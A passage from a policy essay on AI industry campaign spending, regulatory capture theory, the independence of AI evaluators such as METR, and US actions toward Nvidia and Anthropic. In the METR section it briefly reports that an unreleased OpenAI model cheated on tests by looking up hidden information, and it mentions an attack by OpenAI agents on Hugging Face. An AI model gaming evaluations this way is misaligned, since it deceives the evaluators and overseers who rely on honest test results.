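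The industry did not gain an ally from the result either. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers, and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The network probably cared more about warning other candidates than about the Manhattan race. As a warning, the attack seems to have backfired by giving its opponents a reason to organize, which is close to the process Truman described. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported a week after the primary that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived within ten days. The group's organizers attributed the surge to the backlash, though they had an interest in saying so. A new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, also started in June to oppose Leading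 the Future's candidates.

Leading the Future also lost donors. Brockman gave up a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, regretted donating. Hashim and Irwin found that the network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It still had more than $20 million, so it could have spent much more before the election. By then its donors may have doubted that more ads would help.

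### The South Carolina Senate race

Among competitive races in the general election, the industry spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Trump carried by 18 points in 2024.

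Carson, a critic of the industry, told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the result showed that supporting data centers couldn't help a candidate. Some evidence supports this. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and voters restricted data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

But the money arrived late, when Graham was already in trouble, so the donation shouldn't be blamed for the defeat. Republicans were also losing all over the country. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. The main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, and AI super PACs weren't the reason for those losses.

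In a Florida House race, Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Public First, which wanted stricter AI rules, spent about $857,000 through its Republican arm on his Republican challenger, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by five points. Stan notes that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Party seems to explain these results better than AI policy or money does.

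Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, similarly concluded that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The networks also spent little compared with other donors. Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million, including $64 million in a failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. That failure counts against the popular story that crypto money beat Brown in 2024, since the same super PAC spent more against him in the same state two years later and he won.

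### Rivals or one industry

The two networks spent more than $20 million against each other over a single House seat. In Becker's terms, each network's pressure canceled much of the other's. Under the competing-groups model, this counts as real competition, and in some ways it was. Anthropic wants much stricter rules than Leading the Future does. OpenAI was also divided internally, with staff opposing their president's donation.

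On a less flattering reading, people who build or finance AI paid for both campaigns, and voters chose between two positions the industry could accept. CNBC found that the networks' positions overlap more than their ads suggest. Leading the Future supports the final RAISE Act, and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could displace state laws. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI.

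They also have allies in the same places. House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025 to develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others. Leading the Future has endorsed one co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Public First helped another co-chair, Foushee, through her primary. Republicans have comparable connections. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, another political group, include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm.

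Public First sometimes funded the opponents of other industry critics. Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam, was a progressive, and in California the network gave $3 million to a super PAC that supported Wiener for a House seat. Safety advocates were at odds with progressives in primaries in both states. The progressives care more about jobs, electricity prices and data centers than about the catastrophes that worry many AI safety donors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a ban on new data centers until Congress has dealt with all of these issues together. Safety advocates are the larger partner in campaign finance, but Transformer describes them as a very junior partner in the wider coalition because unions and environmental groups have far more members.

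Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, would prefer none of these super PACs existed. But since they do, he told The New Republic, he is glad some of the money favors regulation. That seems fair. The rivalry gives officials a real choice on how strictly to regulate frontier AI models. It does much less for workers who expect to lose their jobs or towns that don't want a data center, because neither network was set up to represent them.

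However, voters restricted data centers in almost every local ballot measure without either network leading the campaign, and their success may have impressed politicians more than any ad. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending. If so, the closed-network model understates the public's influence on issues that visibly affect where people live.

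The new Congress will test both readings. Hashim expects it to pass a bill stricter than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal, in the first few months of 2027. According to the National Law Review, gridlock remains a real possibility. Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded its critics after the election that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. The network could therefore lose every close race and still stop a bill if 41 senators were willing to block it.

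## Whether a regulator that needs the industry's knowledge can judge it independently

If the new Congress creates an AI agency, the agency will depend on developers for much of what it needs to know, including how their AI models behave before release and what it would cost to make them safer. Congress will know less than the agency and will have to rely on its reports. A developer could therefore gain a great deal, without any change in the law, by getting the agency to withhold what it has learned.

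### The price of an honest agency

The economists Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled this problem mathematically in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, published in its final form in 1991. Their model has a firm, an agency and a legislature. The firm does a job at a cost per unit of β − e, where β is how difficult the job is and e is how hard the firm works to save money. The firm knows both numbers. The legislature sees only the cost, so it can't tell whether a high cost comes from a difficult job or a lazy firm.

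A firm with an easy job can pretend that the job is difficult, put in less effort and still meet the cost the legislature expects. To prevent this, the legislature has to let a firm with an easy job keep some extra profit, which economists call an information rent. The agency sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. In this theory, it can hide evidence but can't invent it. The legislature stops paying the rent if the agency reports its proof, and keeps paying if the agency claims to have found nothing.

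The firm therefore has a reason to reward silence. Laffont and Tirole mention bribes, which are uncommon, but also later jobs, personal friendships, help from elected officials and a promise not to criticize the agency in public. These rewards usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If R is the rent, and the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give officials something they value at one dollar, the most it can offer is R/(1 + λ). The legislature has to pay the agency at least that much for reporting an easy job:

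bonus ≥ R / (1 + λ)

Suppose Congress pays a developer to protect its AI models from foreign spies. The work costs either $60 million or $100 million, with equal probability, and the agency has an even chance of finding out which. If the agency reports nothing, Congress pays a fixed $100 million, so a developer whose work costs $60 million keeps $40 million. If the developer has to spend $2 to give officials something worth $1 to them, it can offer them up to $20 million in value for their silence. Congress must match that by paying officials a $20 million bonus for reporting the lower cost. The bonus is worth paying because each such report saves $40 million.

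Congress could instead reimburse part of whatever the developer spends. Suppose this halves the rent to $20 million and the bonus to $10 million. The developer has less reason to economize, so a difficult job costs $124 million when the agency has found nothing. All four cases in the table are equally likely.

| Job | What the agency learns | Congress pays under a fixed price | Congress pays with shared costs |
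|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The job is easy | $80 million, including the bonus | $70 million, including the bonus |
| Easy | Nothing | $100 million | $80 million |
| Difficult | Nothing | $100 million | $124 million |
| Difficult | The job is difficult | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Average** | | **$95 million** | **$93.5 million** |

If the agency were honest without a bonus, the fixed price would cost $90 million on average and shared costs would cost $91 million, so Congress would choose the fixed price. The weaker contract is cheaper only because Congress has to outbid the developer. If waste pushed the cost of the difficult job above $130 million, Congress would do better to keep the fixed price and pay the larger bonus. (The example counts only government spending, while the legislature in the full theory also values the firm's profit.)

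Laffont and Tirole concluded that a legislature worried about capture should reduce what the firm stands to gain from it, by weakening the firm's incentives to cut costs and giving the agency less discretion. In their model's solution, nobody takes a bribe, but the public still pays for the threat of capture through a bonus to the agency and a wasteful contract with the firm. Finding no suspicious payments therefore doesn't show that the threat is harmless.

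An AI safety agency would mostly not pay developers, but a similar argument applies. If tests show that a model is more dangerous than it looks, the agency's silence saves the developer the cost of a delay or a repair. If Congress doubted its testers, it might do better to require the same security measures for every large AI model than to base them on test results. It could also forbid a release until the developer proved the model was safe, which would make the agency's silence useless to the developer. Laffont and Tirole's closest equivalent is a legislature that shuts the firm down unless it accepts the terms for an easy job. The drawback is that the public loses whatever an honest firm with a difficult job would have produced.

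The theory also conflicts with Becker's, in which pressures from opposing groups partly cancel out. Suppose the firm pollutes and nearby residents want it to produce less. A poorly informed legislature orders less output, so the residents, like the firm, can gain from an agency that hides what it knows. The legislature then has to guard against both groups, and better-organized residents can increase the firm's rent unless the legislature can shut the firm down. Similarly, a group that wants to halt all frontier development might prefer that an agency not publish evidence that an AI model is safe.

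Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants what is best for the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. They also assume that the agency's evidence is conclusive once Congress sees it. But AI test results are often open to dispute, so an agency could play down a danger without hiding any of the evidence.

### Information capture and cultural capture

Laffont and Tirole worried about an agency that passes on too little information, whereas the law professor Wendy Wagner worried about one that receives too much. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) defines information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the costs of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulation. US agencies have to consider every comment they receive, and the law doesn't limit how long or how technical a comment can be. Companies can keep sending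 reports, letters and objections until poorer groups can no longer afford to read them all. Once those groups drop out, the agency hears mainly from the companies.

Information capture can happen even if officials are determined to resist the industry and the companies aren't trying to overwhelm anyone. Lengthy comments alone don't prove it, because a complicated rule may need them. Better evidence would be that opponents stopped responding as the record grew, and that the agency then gave way on the points they had stopped contesting. *Rulemaking in the Shade* found that changes made to the EPA's toxic air pollution rules after the comment period favored industry over the public interest by four to one. This is consistent with information capture, but industry may also have had better arguments on some points.

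Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses "cultural capture" to mean influence over officials' beliefs that comes from shared, mostly unspoken assumptions about the world. Officials are more likely to accept a view from people they consider part of their own group, people with high status and people they know socially. This influence can be irrational. In one experiment, people offered more money to players labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the labels at random.

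Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but the person replied, "No, I'm one of you." That person worked for the company's existing regulator. Regulators typically keep a team on site at large banks, which gives officials plenty of time to start thinking of the bank's staff as colleagues.

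Cultural capture is extremely hard to prove. In 2003 a federal banking regulator received more than 2,700 letters about its plan to displace state laws. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed it, but the agency kept the plan's central features. Its officials may have absorbed the banks' outlook, or they may have reasonably believed that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was telling it apart from ordinary ideology.

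A test would have to compare regulators who have different relationships with the industry but judge the same evidence. For example, an agency could give the same test results to inspectors who had spent two years at a developer and to inspectors who had just arrived. If the first group were consistently more lenient, that would suggest cultural capture, although they might also be more lenient because they understood the results better. Kwak doubts that experiments can isolate these influences in actual policymaking, but argues that it would be a mistake to therefore guard only against bribery.

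### Who supplies the evidence in comments on AI

Tran and colleagues tested part of the information capture argument on US AI policy in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model" and kept 40 dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

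The dockets had received 13,698 comments, some of which the researchers had to obtain through freedom of information requests. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as mass-produced copies and supplementary attachments. This left 2,664.

To count the citations, the researchers marked 4,813 pieces of citation text by hand in 101 documents. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract citations from the whole collection, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. Checked against the hand-marked documents, Gemini found about 90% of the sentences that contained citations, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It did slightly worse on links and footnotes. The researchers used fixed rules to sort most of the citations into research, legal sources, government documents and websites, and used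 Claude to help with the rest.

The statistical analysis compared comments of the same length and allowed for differences between dockets and for organizations that comment repeatedly. Each figure in the middle column of the table is the estimate for business, about four citations in a comment of typical length, multiplied by that group's ratio.

| Commenter | Estimated citations | Ratio to business |
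|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |

The ratios are uncertain. The 95% range for civil society groups is 1.8 to 3.0, and the differences among the last four groups in the table are not statistically significant, but the gap between those groups and business is clear. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

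Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between companies and others in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected companies to do it more. In this part of the study, 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Of the businesses' citations to their own research, 64% were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

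These results count against information capture through comments on AI. If developers were winning by supplying evidence that nobody else could match, their comments should contain more evidence than other groups' comments. But comments from universities and civil society groups cite plenty of sources, which officials can use to check the companies' claims.

This evidence doesn't fully test Wagner's argument, though, which is about volume and complexity. The study compares comments of equal length, so it sets aside any advantage companies get from writing longer comments or more of them. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. A comment full of uncited technical claims could also burden an agency more than one with thirty footnotes, because officials would have no easy way to check it. An appendix table lists only 26 dockets for one of the analyses, so that analysis may not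 cover the whole sample.

The study also can't show what companies tell officials in private meetings, or which test results they withhold. A developer that knows its AI model has failed a safety test can tell the agency without citing anything, and the public record will look the same whether or not it does. Tran and colleagues didn't measure effects on policy either, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. A regulator could read a well-documented comment from a university and still do what a company asked for over the phone.

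### Staff, briefings and later jobs

An agency needs its own experts to judge what companies tell it, but most AI experts work for companies. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional staff whose only instruction is that the boss "wants to do something on AI". Staff get much of the knowledge they lack from company briefings, which naturally favor the company's interests.

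Congress used to have a better alternative in its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports from 1972 until the 1990s under a board of legislators from both parties. It cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it, or about $45 million in today's money. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office has more than 100 staff, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it only "better than nothing". Fellowships also place technical experts in congressional offices. Critics say too many of these programs have ties to the technology industry, though a fellow who understands the subject may still be harder to mislead than a staff member who doesn't.

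The shortage tempts regulators to hire from developers, and it gives officials valuable jobs to go to afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer to reward officials with later jobs instead of bribes, because everyone can see that it keeps its promises. When a company visibly hires lenient regulators, current ones can expect similar treatment without the company making an illegal offer. In finance, 148 former employees of regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, according to a count cited by Kwak, but the count does not show whether any of them had been lenient.

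Laffont and Tirole point out that a complete ban on officials moving to the industry is expensive when few people have the necessary expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz found that it was usually more efficient to make permission to leave depend on what an official had reported. For example, an official who had found a serious fault in a developer's AI model might be free to work for that developer later, while one who had approved the model would have to wait. Such a rule could tempt officials to exaggerate faults, so someone else would need to check their reports.

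Government can also pay more. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits to help it compete for experts. But higher pay wouldn't settle every concern about a former developer's loyalties. Collin Burns lasted only four days at CAISI, even though he gave up his Anthropic equity. An agency that disqualifies people for any past industry job will have trouble finding anyone who can interpret test results.

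### Access to the AI models

Even a well-paid government tester depends on developers for access to their models. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so developers can decide not to renew them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same weakness among outside evaluators in general. It found that developers typically give them limited access to the model, limited technical information and little time. Tests done under these conditions can miss a danger or make a model look more dangerous than it is.

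Developers have some good reasons to limit outside access to their AI models. An evaluator with broad access could leak trade secrets, and supporting outside tests takes staff time. But developers also choose who gets access and in what form, and people who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) explains. A tester who expects to need access to a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice.

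Government testers have more bargaining power than this suggests. Since the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, a developer that shut out the department's testing center would take a serious risk. But senior officials hold this power, and a tester can't count on their support if the White House is on good terms with the developer.

### Whether METR and other evaluators are independent

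Private evaluators need the same access but have no government powers to obtain it. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help and whether they might escape human control. Dario Amodei named METR as a suitable choice for Anthropic's embedded evaluators, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

METR's critics object to its ties with the companies it assesses. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and several of its researchers came from the leading developers. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reported that one of them, Joe Benton, had just moved from Anthropic. METR also receives free access to models and large amounts of free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others.

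Some of METR's donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders, although Xataka adds that this doesn't mean the Amodei family funds METR. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials almost ruled out using outside evaluators because they distrusted the evaluators' connections to the movement, and that David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump nevertheless endorsed outside auditors in the September accord.

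METR depends on donations, and raised $71 million in six months in 2026. It does not accept money from the developers it evaluates or from their employees. In a forum post, Barnes wrote that METR had never taken payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. Barnes explained that METR hires people who might otherwise work for developers because judging a developer's safety arguments requires up-to-date knowledge of how that developer trains its models. METR also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

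Barnes also had a personal conflict of interest, having kept OpenAI shares after leaving the company. In another post, Barnes said that OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and had refused to let the shares be donated directly to charity. In September 2021, Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the shares' value, which removed most but not all of the financial interest.

Critics mainly charge that METR is too close to developers, which should lead it to play down dangers, and that its donors' beliefs drive its work, which should lead it to exaggerate them. Both could be true if METR were alarmist about AI in general but gentle with Anthropic, which is roughly what Sacks suspects. METR has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. It reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by looking up hidden information, and it helped investigate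 the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Those findings are good evidence that METR doesn't simply protect the companies that give it access, but they wouldn't reassure someone who thinks it favors Anthropic over OpenAI. A fairer test would be whether METR is equally hard on both companies when they give it the same access. Its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, allows some comparison because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it test internal AI models and examine unpublished evidence.

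For that report, METR gave each company a private report, and the company then decided which unpublished evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the public version, so a developer couldn't rewrite a damaging conclusion. It could still withhold the evidence that would have convinced readers.

Embedding evaluators in a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, should give them much better information. It also puts them in the position of the bank regulators in Kwak's story, who worked on site and came to identify with the bank. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses rotating evaluators, but warns that each new one would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. It also calls excluding everyone with past ties to a developer impractical, and instead recommends that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, keep full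 editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the result.

Many AI experts own shares in frontier developers, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes barring only lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company under review. Other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't stop an auditor with shares from going easy on the company.

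In October 2026, soon after making plans to embed evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. The company may have had a legitimate secret to protect, but staff who fear dismissal will tell an embedded evaluator less, whatever the contract allows. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

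Better access would not fix the tests themselves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test settings. The problem grows when many AI agents work together. As long as results need so much interpretation, the evaluators' friends and donors matter a great deal, because another team cannot settle what a result means simply by repeating the test. A regulator without experts of its own will have to take somebody's word for it.

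## What happened at agencies that already govern parts of AI

The US Commerce Department has already had to rely on a company's records to judge that company's business. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad, and in May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for details of sales to a suspected smuggler. The bureau's dealings with Nvidia, the US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, and the EU AI Office's work on a code of practice are three tests of how influence works when an agency has real power over the AI industry.

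### Nvidia's licenses to sell to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. In July it promised to grant the licenses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before, and Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, called the reversal a massive win for Huang. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the limits had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, which was holding back minerals that American manufacturers needed. Huang may have persuaded Trump to allow the sales, or Trump may already have been prepared to trade the limits away.

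John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object to the sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. In an iron triangle, the congressional committee would have defended the sales. Moolenaar had supported the ban on H20 sales and wanted new rules based on the best chips that China could make for itself.

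Nvidia won a larger concession that December, when Trump let it sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government would take a 25% fee, which gave it a financial interest in the sales. In January 2026, a Commerce rule required the bureau to review each application for such licenses instead of presuming it would refuse them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says Huang also lobbied successfully to keep new chip limits out of the 2025 defense bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

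By May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, about 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and they account for 31% of the approved chips. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

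The figures partly support both sides. A bureau that Nvidia controlled would probably have approved more than a quarter of the requests, although some of the rest may have been pending. But 879,868 chips is a lot for an agency that until recently had presumed it would deny such requests. Few of the chips seem to have reached China. Mathur noted in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records listed the orders as "not shipped". A Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Chinese buyers' decisions may also have affected how many chips were sent, so the shipments are weaker evidence about influence than the approvals are.

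### What Commerce and Nvidia say about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, was suspected of smuggling. Its case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents, and critics suspect that the lawyers' call slowed the investigation.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe* summarizes a different account, which the two departments gave in November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department later took over because the case had become criminal. The departments also said they had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

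This account makes the transfer look ordinary, but it came from the officials whose conduct was in question, and their joint statement praised Lutnick by name. Their record in other smuggling cases also doesn't explain why Commerce took until November 2026 to put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a delay that Senator Maria Cantwell complained about in a letter to Lutnick.

The *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" listing, either from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia says Commerce had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If so, Commerce allowed sales to a company it was investigating for smuggling. That would be a serious failure unless the investigators were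 deliberately tracing the chips, and neither department has said they were.

Lutnick faces a separate allegation from the *New York Times* that he tried to weaken limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. One company that might have benefited was a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. House Democrats are investigating whether his family's Nvidia holdings influenced his decisions. This is so far only an allegation, but it would be a simpler kind of influence than any of the theories describe, because the official would not need a lobbyist to tell him what the industry wanted.

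### Whether publicity broke a closed network

The Megaspeed story became a national scandal on October 29, 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang then acknowledged an affair. China denies that she was an intelligence asset, and the attorney general has said investigators have not reached a conclusion on that allegation. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

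Policy moved quickly in the same month:

- On November 16 Commerce issued a rule requiring licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that would supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.
- On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records, which the government rarely releases.
- On November 23 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them.
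- The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the next defense bill.

This looks like a strong case for the conditional model. Newspapers had already covered Megaspeed in October 2025. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* described allegations that the company had passed about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors to Chinese users. Two months later Trump approved the H200 sales, so publicity about a smuggling network was evidently not enough to prevent the approval. The 2026 scandal centered on a famous executive and broke five days before an election in which the president's party lost Congress. With so much changing at once, nobody can tell how much of the reaction was due to the scandal. Officials may also have started writing the November 16 rule before October 29, since 18 days is a very short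 time for a complicated regulation.

It is also doubtful that there was a classic closed network to break. Nvidia had an agency that approved many of its sales and a president who liked its chief executive, but the congressional committees, which in such a network would protect the agency and its industry, were hostile throughout. Huang spent more than 11 hours in closed session with leaders of two House committees, and Mast then accused him of "willful blindness". The Senate Banking Committee, which Republicans still run, authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refuses to appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The closed-network model fits the 2025 defense bill better, if Warren's account is right, because Congress as a whole left Nvidia alone even though several members wanted to act.

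Partly in his own defense, Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

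The White House seems to have held most of the power over chip policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although Commerce issued it. Nvidia kept its access to the president through the worst of the scandal. Warren pointed out that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards a White House ballroom. Huang said he didn't believe Trump had expected anything in return for helping him get his job back, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Nvidia sought favor through the donations, but it is unclear what it would have received without them, since Trump also wanted a trade deal with China.

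The new rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement by filing reports. Officials have a security reason to trust American companies more. The exemption still gives American cloud providers an advantage over local rivals in these five growing markets, even though most people will remember the rule as a defeat for industry. That advantage is relevant to Stigler's theory of regulation.

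### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

While Nvidia was winning licenses, the same administration was trying to cut off Anthropic, another leading AI company. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

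On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both gave their orders on social media. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), points out that neither cited a legal authority. A few days later the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each under a different law, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

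| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the law covers** | Risks to the Pentagon's supply chain | Risks to federal procurement |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| **Result** | Struck down in August 2026 | Upheld in September 2026, by two votes to one |
| **Main reason** | The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech | Anthropic's limits on use could compromise military operations |

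In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be strange if it suspected the company of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The majority in Washington thought the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the company's petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes. Anthropic objects that, on that reading, a law aimed at hostile foreigners would cover almost any contractor that limits how the government uses its product.

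The September ruling stands for now. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the administration opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

### Three weeks without Fable

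The Commerce Department pressured Anthropic in another way in June. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Commerce told the company to block all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

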